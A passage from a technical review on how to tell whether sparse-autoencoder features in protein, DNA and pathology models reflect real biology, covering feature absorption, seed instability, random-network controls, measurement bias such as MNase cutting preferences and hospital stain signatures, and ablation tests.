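A general feature can also survive but fail to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose that zinc and calcium sites are common enough to get their own features, along m + z and m + c, while all the rarer metals share a general feature along m. At a zinc site, the zinc feature already reconstructs the whole activity. If the general feature fired too, it would increase the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training pushes it not to fire there. This effect is called *feature absorption*. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may fail to fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

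If zinc and calcium make up 70% of the annotated metal sites, the general feature's recall is 0.3 and its F1 is at most 0.46, so it goes unmatched. It now marks "metal sites other than zinc and calcium", a category that no vocabulary lists. A researcher who looked only at the sites where the feature fires might conclude that they form an unrecognised class, when the class exists only because two other features fire on the zinc and calcium sites in its place.

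According to *A is for Absorption*, absorption is more common in wider or sparser dictionaries. Researchers who choose a large dictionary to find rarer concepts are therefore likely to find gaps in more of their general features.

### Merging

The same pressure can join unrelated concepts in a single feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can represent any coloured shape, but two have to be active at a time. A large dictionary has room for nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to be active.

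Suppose each kind of metal site occurs in enzymes, DNA-binding proteins and secreted proteins. A large dictionary might have a feature for zinc sites in DNA-binding proteins. That feature covers only a fraction of zinc sites and a fraction of DNA-binding proteins, so it may match neither term even though both are in the vocabulary.

Concepts that nearly always occur together can merge in a small dictionary too. If almost every zinc site in the training proteins had the same arrangement of cysteines, one feature could reconstruct both the arrangement and the zinc. A researcher would need proteins with the arrangement but no zinc, or the reverse, to find out which one the feature responds to.

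### Features that almost never or almost always fire

Some features rarely fire. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, class a feature as dead if it fires on fewer than one input token in a million. Only 0.1% of the features in their trained dictionaries were dead. But a feature just above that limit would fire about ten times in ten million residues, and ten examples are little evidence for deciding whether it marks nickel sites or only appears to by coincidence.

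Some training procedures also bring inactive features back into use. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, marked a feature as dead after 20 batches without activity and trained it to reconstruct the error left by the other features. Such a feature may pick up a rare concept that the dictionary had missed, or it may fit a mixture of leftover errors.

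An artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that dictionaries are generally poor at recovering rare concepts. They built activities from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much rarer than others, an autoencoder with a top-k rule recovered 43% of all the directions. Three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all among the most frequent. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activities. Most features in the three weaker dictionaries must have been duplicates or directions that corresponded to nothing.

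The top-k rule did best in this test, which didn't include the plain penalty that Simon and Zou use. The test also used artificial concepts that were independent of one another. Korznikov and colleagues expect real concepts to be harder to recover because they are not independent.

At the other extreme, a feature that fires on nearly every residue works much like the constant offset b. Any information it carries is in how strongly it fires. If 2% of residues bind metal, a feature that is always on but fires more strongly near metal has a precision of about 0.02 when any activity counts as firing. Simon and Zou's higher cut-offs might still reveal the match, but a method based only on whether the feature is on would miss it.

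### The case against canonical units

Splitting, absorption and merging all raise the question of whether any one dictionary is the right one. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature divides into others. They argue that sparse autoencoders don't find such a set.

To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. An inserted feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. The second-smallest dictionary had 657 such features out of 1,536, including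 one for the phrase "make sure".

A larger dictionary adds some new information and redivides what a smaller one already captures. Adding features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, a test Leask and colleagues call stitching, could help sort unmatched features in proteins. A new nickel feature should improve the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of nickel sites. A zinc feature added beside the general metal feature would worsen the reconstruction of zinc sites, because both features contain the same metal component.

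Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. For the "Einstein" direction, these included features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words with a capital E. Given descriptions of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

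These components are clearly meaningful, but they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The sum m + z can also be split into m and z even if the network's later layers never use the two parts separately. The experiment therefore shows that the features can be divided, but not which level of division the network uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

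If they are right, a statement such as "this network has 7,000 unknown concepts" means little unless it names the dictionary that produced the count. A particular unmatched feature can still mark a real pattern, but the claim needs to be about the pattern in the proteins, because a different dictionary might divide that pattern into different features.

### Retraining with another seed

A *seed* determines the random numbers from which an autoencoder starts training. If a feature appears with one seed but not with another, the network's activity alone did not determine it. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seeds differed.

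They then paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine. They did this once with the directions the autoencoder uses to detect features and once with the directions it uses to rebuild the activity. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features from the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features were not shared with any of the other eight.

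Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.06 in the 320 dimensions of the small ESM-2, so a cosine of 0.7 is far beyond chance. But it still allows an angle of 45 degrees. In the metal example, the general feature m + (z + s + c)/3 has a cosine of 0.82 with the zinc feature. If one seed produced the general feature and another produced the three specific ones, the general feature would count as reproduced even though the second dictionary lacks it. One-to-one pairing would match the general feature with one specific feature and leave the other two as orphans.

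Gerasimov and colleagues followed up with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features from one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% did and unstable if at most 5% did. They let several features share a partner, but one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same result. In their main setting, about half the features were stable and a tenth unstable. The sparsity rule made a large difference:

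| Sparsity rule | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| Learned threshold per feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

InterPLM corresponds to the first row, and the dictionaries of Kendiukhov and Biohub correspond to the two top-k rows. If the pattern carries over from GPT-2 to biological networks, seed dependence is a smaller concern for InterPLM than for the other two. More training doesn't seem to remove seed dependence. With the top-k rule, the unstable share levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

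The stable share here is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two numbers measure different things in different networks. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries share fewer features, and their dictionaries were at least twice as large as the ones here. It is reasonable to check a feature from a single training run before treating it as reproducible, though one extra seed gives only a rough answer.

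### What instability and stability imply

An unstable feature can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from one seed rarely reappeared individually in another, yet together they spanned nearly the same region of the activity space as the other seed's unstable features. Suppose that the directions z, s and c all lie in one plane, perhaps because the sites differ mainly in two properties. Many other sets of directions could describe that plane about as well. One seed may produce features close to z, s and c, while another produces features that lie between them. Both sets would then span the same plane and preserve the information about metals, even though no single feature recurs.

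Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in an artificial test with 80 independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The independent directions reappeared almost perfectly with every seed, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied a region much larger than a plane, effectively spanning about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The researchers say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

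An unstable feature may also represent a specific concept that most runs happen to miss. One of Paulo and Belrose's orphans fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87, but its closest partner had a cosine of only 0.10. A rare protein motif could be missed in the same way. Such cases are not typical, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones and more often followed surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Instability should lower our confidence that a feature is worth pursuing, but it doesn't rule the feature out.

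A stable feature can still be a dictionary artifact. Absorption follows from the sparsity rule and how common each concept is, and a new seed changes neither. The feature for metal sites other than zinc and calcium could therefore return in every run. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training, which made their features more reproducible, also increases absorption. Repeating the extraction with a different dictionary size and k is a better check for absorption and splitting than changing the seed.

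*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that even when a dictionary works well, its features are not guaranteed to be reproducible.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A feature can come from the input rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers check for this by looking for features in a network with the same design but random weights. In Simon and Zou's control, these features matched single amino acids but no biological concept. Even with random weights, a network produces similar activity each time it receives the same amino acid, so an autoencoder can find 20 groups, one for each amino acid, without any learned biology. Cysteines hold many zinc ions in place, so a feature that simply fires on cysteines will partly overlap with zinc sites. The control shows how much overlap to expect from amino acid identity alone.

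Simon and Zou tried six sets of training settings per layer for the scrambled network and 20 for the real one, which gave the real network more chances to match. This seems unlikely to explain a drop from thousands of matches to none.

Results for language models were less reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random input vector.

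The two results are compatible because the scores measure different things. A description such as "fires on cysteine" is easy to write and predicts a feature's activity well, so a random network can score highly. Matching Swiss-Prot's biological concepts requires patterns that a random network doesn't have. Heap and colleagues did find that features from random networks were simpler. They tended to fire on one or a few tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, did not become more abstract in later layers.

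This is a particular problem for unmatched features, because they have no vocabulary match to support them and researchers often rely on descriptions instead. Stability is more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the features could still get high description scores.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version the feature directions were fixed, and in another they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The second version came close to ordinary autoencoders on standard measures. Its features scored 0.88 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and it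 explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%.

The second version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a direction that training selected. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 58%. These fixed dictionaries still matched the ordinary ones in one test of how well a single feature can identify a concept, with 70% accuracy for both. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance.

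Simon and Zou's control scrambles the network, so it doesn't address this possibility. Extracting features from the unscrambled ESM-2 along fixed random directions would show how many Swiss-Prot matches a large dictionary gets without learning its directions. An unmatched feature would then be more credible if it did something the random dictionary's features did not, such as marking one consistent structure across unrelated proteins.

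### Looking for the feature in another model

If two networks that are built differently yield the same feature, it is less likely to be a quirk of one autoencoder. The May 2026 preprint *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares ESM-2 with ESM-3, which can also take protein structures as input. It reports that 78% of features converge between the two models, versus 14.2% in a permuted comparison.

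We can roughly correct for chance. If a share t of the features truly converge and the rest match at the chance rate, then t + 0.142(1 − t) = 0.78, so t is about 74%. Agreement on this scale is hard to explain as an accident of two separate dictionaries. The converging features also identified functional sites much better than those found in only one network, with an AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.661. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true site scores higher than a randomly chosen non-site, so 0.5 is chance.)

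But permutation removes all correspondence, including trivial matches. Any two protein networks receive the same 20 amino acids, so dictionaries from two scrambled networks would probably agree on features for cysteine or glycine. Comparing scrambled versions of ESM-2 and ESM-3 would give a stricter baseline than 14.2%, because it would show how much agreement comes from the input alone.

The agreement may also be loose. The features in ESM-3 that respond most to structure have an r of 0.54 with ESM-2. If r is the correlation between a feature's activity and that of its closest counterpart, the two share only about 29% of their variance. A general metal feature in one network and a zinc feature in the other might well be matched this way.

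Agreement between models doesn't rule out a dataset artifact, since the two networks may share training proteins. A feature that appears in only one model may reflect something the other was too small to learn or had no access to. The AUROC of 0.661 is low but above chance, so the features found in only one network contain some information about function.

### Testing sensitivity

Researchers usually interpret a feature from the inputs on which it fires, which can't reveal inputs of the same kind on which it doesn't fire. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of all inputs of that kind on which it fires, and absorption would lower it.

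In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often language model features activate on texts similar to those that already activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 activating texts, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of the feature, so a poor description could not affect the result. Human judges then compared the generated texts with the originals without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures therefore mostly occurred because the feature missed suitable texts, not because the generated texts were poor matches.

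In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With ten texts, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.9 would score 0.5 or lower only about once in 600 tries, so chance accounts for few of the 82. Average sensitivity fell with dictionary size, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages may overstate sensitivity for rare features, because Tian and colleagues left out any feature that fired too rarely or that failed on shortened versions of its own examples. This excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries.

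For proteins, researchers can use real sequences instead of generated text. To test a supposed metal-binding feature, they would collect proteins that the autoencoder had not seen and whose metal sites are known from experimental structures, then count the sites where the feature fires. The pattern of misses matters as much as the number. If the feature misses 40% of the sites and nearly all of those bind zinc, the researchers would look for a zinc feature that fires there. If one exists, absorption is the likely explanation, and the two features together may cover the concept. If the misses follow no such pattern, the feature may detect something that only some metal sites share, such as a particular arrangement of cysteines.

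Testing an unmatched feature this way requires a stated hypothesis, because no annotation defines which inputs should activate it. The hypothesis for f/8386 is that it detects the hexapeptide helix, and CATH already lists proteins with that fold. If f/8386 fired on the enzymes in that list but on none of the ion transporters, "hexapeptide helix" would be too broad a name for it, unless another feature in the dictionary covered the transporters.

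## When the feature reflects how the data were made

A feature that is stable across dictionaries and networks can still be a dataset artifact, because the data depend on biology and also on the enzyme that cut the DNA, the hospital that stained the tissue and the species that biologists chose to sequence. A network can learn the effects of these choices accurately, and the error arises only when a researcher mistakes them for facts about proteins, genomes or tumours.

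### How data collection creates patterns

*Measurement bias* occurs when an instrument or reagent responds to something other than the quantity of interest. For example, biologists use the enzyme MNase to find stretches of DNA that proteins protect from cutting. But MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others, so the resulting maps partly reflect this bias. *Batch effects* and *site effects* occur when samples processed together share technical characteristics. Slides from one hospital may have the same stain and scanner, and a network can learn to recognise the combination.

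Uneven sampling can produce a misleading feature even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose 60% of a network's training proteins come from one group of bacteria, which tends to use lysine where other organisms use arginine. Whether a protein comes from this group helps predict its hidden amino acids, so the network may form a feature for the group. The feature would fire on proteins with unrelated functions and match no functional term. A researcher might suspect that these proteins share an unknown function, but the feature would reflect only that they come from the same group of bacteria.

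Hospitals can also differ in the mix of patients in their samples. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied tumour slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection with slides from many hospitals. Only the University of Chicago contributed breast cancer slides mostly from patients of African ancestry. A network could therefore appear to detect ancestry in the tissue when it was only recognising that hospital's stain.

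Near-duplicate sequences make a pattern look better supported than it is. Suppose a feature fires on 100 proteins, all of which carry a term that applies to 10% of proteins. If the 100 were independent, the probability of this by chance would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If they are near-copies of just two proteins, sequenced repeatedly in different bacterial strains, the probability is about 1 in 100. Duplicates also encourage memorisation, because storing one odd stretch of sequence improves the network's predictions each time a copy appears in training. Researchers can reduce both problems by grouping similar sequences and counting each group once.

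Contamination means material from another source has entered the data. If an insect genome included DNA from bacteria living on the insect, a network trained on it could learn a feature that links bacterial genes to insect DNA. That feature might look like evidence that the insect had acquired bacterial genes, when the sample was simply impure.

### An enzyme's preferences in nucleosome maps

An example from yeast shows how researchers can find a measurement bias inside a network and remove it. Yeast DNA winds around protein spools, and each spool with its roughly 150 letters of DNA is called a *nucleosome*. In MNase-seq, biologists use the enzyme MNase to digest the exposed DNA between nucleosomes, then sequence the remaining fragments. Each fragment should begin and end at the edges of a nucleosome. But MNase cuts DNA rich in the letters A and T much more readily than other DNA, so where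 the fragments end also depends on the DNA sequence.

In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how often DNA fragments start and end at each position of the yeast genome. The network builds on BPNet, an earlier design for protein-binding data. They examined it with their method PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), which attributes predictions to individual letters of DNA rather than extracting features. Its users also have to separate the effects of biology from those of laboratory procedure.

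PISA computes P(i→j), the contribution of the letter at position i to the predicted signal at position j. For each j, these contributions add up to the difference between the prediction for the real sequence and the average prediction for shuffled versions of it. Researchers usually compute a letter's contribution to the whole output, which hides where the letter acts. A referee pointed out in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) that an existing method, DeepSHAP, already computes the numbers that PISA uses. McAnany and colleagues agreed that the novelty was in the idea and its applications.

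If we plot P(i→j) as a grid, the cutting preference of the enzyme MNase appears as a narrow diagonal band, because a DNA letter affects cutting only within a few positions of itself. Sequences that position nucleosomes act over hundreds of letters and form vertical stripes. The band was strong in the uncorrected model, which means much of what the network had learned was about MNase.

### Subtracting the bias

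To remove a bias, researchers need to estimate it separately. For ATAC-seq, a method that uses a different enzyme, McAnany and colleagues trained a bias model on closed regions of the genome, where the biological signal is weak. This approach is hard to apply to MNase-seq, so they used the two ends of each fragment instead.

A letter that helps to position a nucleosome should affect both ends of the fragment equally. A letter that only attracts the enzyme should affect just the end next to it. Let P₅ and P₃ be the contributions to the predicted left and right ends. For a letter i near a left end at position j,

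P₅(i→j) = nucleosome effect + enzyme effect

P₃(i→j + 179) = nucleosome effect

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves the enzyme effect. The distance of 179 letters, close to the average fragment length, is the shift at which the two grids agreed best away from the biased areas. The researchers set the difference to zero more than 13 letters from the diagonal. They then summed it over all i, which gave an estimate of the bias at each position in the genome.

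Next they trained one network on this estimate, fixed its weights, and trained a second network alongside it so that the two together matched the experimental data:

ln P(experiment) = f(ln P(bias)) + ln P(biology)

Each P is the probability of finding a fragment end at a given position, and f is a simple fitted curve that adjusts the bias estimate to the data. The second network only has to learn what the bias network can't explain.

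After this correction, the strong signal near the fragment ends disappeared. The sequences that most influenced the corrected model included the binding sites of Abf1 and Reb1, two proteins known to position nucleosomes. They also included runs of the letter A (polyA) and the motif CGCG, which the remodelling protein Rsc3 recognises. The uncorrected model had also learned relevant motifs, but they were hard to distinguish from the many that reflected the enzyme.

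The most obvious control for enzyme bias is to digest bare DNA, which has no nucleosomes. According to the *Peer Review File*, a bias model trained on such data was hardly better than no correction. An existing statistical method, seqOutBias, did considerably better, but McAnany and colleagues' own correction left the least bias. They measured bias by the strength of PISA contributions near the fragment ends, which is very close to the quantity their method subtracts, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

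The subtraction also assumes that biology affects both ends equally. Partly unwrapped nucleosomes break this assumption, and one referee worried that real signal could leak into the bias estimate and be lost. In response, the researchers retrained the bias model on regions with uniform fragment lengths and saw no difference. They also varied the 179-letter shift. Once it was off by five letters or more, the bias model began to learn about the starts of genes, though little biological signal leaked even when it was off by ten.

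Neither check addresses the opposite error, in which the subtraction leaves an effect of the enzyme in the model as if it were biology. This would happen if MNase completely digested some nucleosomes more readily than others, because both ends of the fragment would disappear together.

### Evidence for the remaining pattern

With the corrected model, McAnany and colleagues also found a less familiar feature, which they called a barrier: a point where something in the sequence seemed to stop a disturbance from spreading. They inserted an Abf1 site at every position in the genome and recorded how the predicted nucleosomes changed. The effect was often larger on one side, so they subtracted the total change to the right of the insertion from the total change to the left. Barriers were the points where the larger effect switched from the left side to the right. They repeated the procedure with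 three other motifs, applied two scoring rules to each of the four, and kept the 4,498 barriers that passed at least seven of the eight tests.

They compared the barriers with Micro-C data. These data show which nucleosomes touch in three dimensions, and therefore where larger chromatin domains begin and end. More than half of the barriers were within 100 letters of a Micro-C domain boundary, and half of the boundaries were within 87 letters of a barrier. The yeast genome has about 12 million letters, so randomly placed boundaries would fall that close to a barrier only about 6–7% of the time. But this baseline is too lenient, because barriers and boundaries both concentrate at the starts of genes. A stricter test would compare the barriers with random positions near gene starts.

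Micro-C also cuts chromatin with MNase, so it isn't a fully independent check either. The agreement still counts as evidence, because a local cutting preference doesn't explain why distant nucleosomes touch. The shared enzyme is a greater concern for polyA, since MNase prefers AT-rich DNA. Chemical mapping would be a better check on polyA because it uses a modified histone (one of the spool proteins) instead of an enzyme to cut DNA.

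A referee also objected that the barriers might be trivial. Biologists already know that Abf1 and Reb1 hold nucleosomes in place, so a model trained on nucleosome data would naturally show that their binding sites resist disturbance. McAnany and colleagues replied that most barriers lacked either a mapped motif or a measured binding peak for the known proteins nearby. Many had several polyA runs instead. No known yeast protein binds these runs, and the researchers say they don't understand how combinations of them could form a domain boundary. Biologists had long known that polyA runs often lie between nucleosomes, so the new claim is their role in domain boundaries.

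The researchers also used the model to find three mutations near the gene *PHO5* that should shift a nucleosome off a particular binding site. When they made these mutations in living yeast, the nucleosome moved as predicted. They measured two other designs, and only one behaved as predicted. They again used MNase-seq, but the enzyme's preference is the same in the original and edited strains except near the mutations, so it can't easily explain the shift. However, the *PHO5* design worked by creating a new Abf1 site, so it supports the model in general more than it supports the polyA barriers.

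### Hospital signatures in cancer slides

In tumour images, the technical signature is harder to isolate because it combines tissue preparation, stain, scanner and image processing. Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital that submitted a TCGA slide. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers. A network given only clinical information, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the result. With standard methods for equalising colour, the AUROC still exceeded 0.85 for every cancer.

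The problem persists in *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on unlabelled slides that researchers then adapt to many tasks. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 image patches from five cancers and five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar internal representation and calculated a robustness index:

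R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its representations with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type. When Phikon-v2's representations led to a wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that wrong type came from the same centre more than 95% of the time, against 20% by chance. Because each slide supplied ten patches, up to nine of a patch's neighbours could come from its own slide. These neighbours count in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and pull it towards 1, so the index may understate how much the models differ.

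A later version of the index ignores neighbours that share both cancer type and centre, and runs from 0 to 1. It is part of PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 models, none of which was fully robust.

An average can hide the images on which a model does badly. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 image tiles of tumour or normal tissue, fewer than half the tiles contributed to the index for each of the 20 pathology models they tested. They therefore scored every tile separately. Their margin is positive if tiles of the same tissue class from other centres lie closer than tiles of the other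 class from the same centre. If it is zero or negative, the centre matters at least as much as the biology. These are some of their results:

| Model | Accuracy for tumour or normal | Accuracy for centre | Tiles with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98% | 93% | 9% |
| Virchow2 | 99% | 96% | 13% |
| UNI | 98% | 99.9% | 65% |
| Hibou-L | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on ordinary photographs) | 92% | 91% | 35% |

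Hibou-L and GenBio-PathFM recognise tumours about equally well, so accuracy on the medical task is a poor guide to how much a model relies on the centre. DINOv2-B could identify the centre with 91% accuracy without any training on pathology, which suggests that much of the signature consists of general visual properties. All 20 pathology models did at least slightly better. An older study, *Biased data, biased AI*, found a similar difference in TCGA. A network trained on non-medical images could identify the contributing institution with 70% accuracy, and one with the same design trained to classify cancers reached 86%.

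These studies measured whole representations rather than features from a dictionary, so they don't show what share of unmatched features are site signatures. But they make a site signature a serious possible explanation for any unmatched feature in a pathology model.

### Comparing features with recorded variables

The easiest test is to check whether a feature's activity correlates with a recorded technical variable, such as hospital, scanner, sequencing date or error rate. Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026) ran a similar test on features from the DNA model Evo 2 in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*. Their data were structural variants (here, insertions and deletions of at least 50 DNA letters) that a program had called from sequencing reads, and they used a curated reference set to determine which calls were real. Of 3,700 features that fired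 on more than five variants in the test data, 812 leaned towards real variants and 377 towards false ones. One feature fired only on false calls, and Kalra and colleagues class it as a technical artifact. Another fired mostly on deletions of Alu elements, a common kind of repeated sequence in the human genome.

Some of the 377 features may fire disproportionately on false calls by chance. About 12% of all calls were false, so a feature that fired on six variants at random would hit at least two false ones about 15% of the time, which is enough to pass the researchers' threshold. Chance is much less likely to explain the feature that fired only on false calls, since even six false calls out of six would have a probability of about 3 in a million.

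A correlation with errors also doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact. Evo 2 receives the DNA sequence, not the sequencing reads, so it can't detect a faulty read directly. The feature that fires on false calls probably responds to a kind of sequence where the program makes mistakes, perhaps a repeat that is hard to align. In that case the feature marks something real in the genome, and only the variant calls are wrong.

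### Testing within a source and on a new one

If a feature seems to mark tumours, researchers can test whether it still separates tumour from normal tissue among slides from a single hospital. If it does, differences between hospitals can't explain the result. But a hospital may have changed its stain or scanner over time, so the test needs to compare slides that also share these conditions. The slides also need to include enough of each group being compared. Howard and colleagues, for example, had only three patients with European ancestry among the 20 University of Chicago patients they used to examine false predictions of ancestry.

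Holding out whole hospitals tests whether a pattern generalises to new sources. Howard and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation, in which slides from one hospital can be in both the training and test sets, with a version that never split a hospital's slides between the two. Of 56 patient and tumour characteristics that networks could predict in the ordinary version, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. For ancestry in breast cancer, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. Predictions of *TP53* gene mutations in breast cancer held up, as did most predictions with a clear basis in the tissue's appearance.

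A drop in performance doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact because, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge, a real biological association that exists at only one site would also disappear. Success on a new source is stronger evidence, but only if the source is really new. Midnight-12k, a model trained only on TCGA slides, ranked first of 20 on Grisi and colleagues' TCGA benchmark and seventh on Camelyon. They caution that overlap with the training data may explain part of its TCGA result. Two hospitals may also use the same scanner, just as MNase-seq and Micro-C use the same enzyme. A measurement that works on a different principle is therefore more informative than more data from the same kind of instrument.

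### Removing a bias that overlaps with biology

Researchers can also try to remove the bias and see whether the feature survives. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against stain and scanner differences raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores tending towards 0.9. But a measure of how well neighbouring images agree on the biological class fell slightly on the TCGA data. The earlier PathoROB evaluation cited in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* found that even combining stain normalisation with batch correction did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

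Removing artifacts can also remove real information. If one hospital treats mostly advanced cancers, removing everything that identifies the hospital may remove information about cancer stage. McAnany and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in their ATAC-seq data from fruit flies. A repeat of the letters C and A produced a small dip in the signal, which they interpret as biological, but a similar repeat was part of the enzyme's bias. They concluded that the two were distinct, though a cruder correction might have removed both.

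None of these methods works directly on a variable that nobody recorded. Howard and colleagues did not test whether their networks detected JPEG compression, although they cite another study in which JPEG quality had a strong effect on classification in TCGA. If the files don't record how the images were compressed, researchers can't correlate a feature with compression, hold compression constant or model it separately. Data from a new source may expose the problem if the new images don't have the same problem.

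If the technical variable is recorded but coincides perfectly with the biology, a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose all 100 tumour slides come from hospital A and all 100 normal slides from hospital B. A feature that fires on every slide from A could mark tumours or A's stain, and another thousand slides collected the same way would not show which. Ten normal slides from A would be far more useful, because if the feature fired on all ten, it could not be specific to tumours.

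## What removing a feature from the model shows

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature inside the network and measure what happens to the output. Database matches, retrained dictionaries and checks for bias don't show this, though they help explain where the feature comes from and which inputs it fires on.

### Ablation and steering

*Ablation* means removing a feature's contribution during a computation. Researchers run the network up to the layer that the feature came from and subtract the feature from that layer's activity x wherever it is active:

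x' = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The later layers then finish the computation as usual. If g stands for those layers, the effect of the ablation is g(x') − g(x), the difference between the altered output and the normal one. In ESM-2, this might be a change in the predicted probability of a hidden amino acid.

*Steering* sets the feature to a chosen strength c instead:

x' = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Ablation is the special case where c = 0. According to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), its advantage is having no strength to tune. A researcher who steers can keep raising c until something happens, by which point the activity may be unlike anything the network produces on real inputs. Jedryszek and colleagues explain that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to change the prediction, while removing it tests whether the model depends on it.

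Some researchers ablate a feature by replacing the original activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus that feature. This also discards whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Kendiukhov's dictionary for layer 11 of Geneformer explains 81.6% of the variance, so almost a fifth would be lost along with the feature. If the comparison run uses the original activity, the measured effect includes both losses. Simon and Zou avoid this problem in their steering experiments by adding the reconstruction error back.

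The result of an ablation can also depend on the dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this in an image network by ablating a feature and then its partner in a dictionary trained from another seed. The second ablation counts as reproducing the first if the difference between their effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

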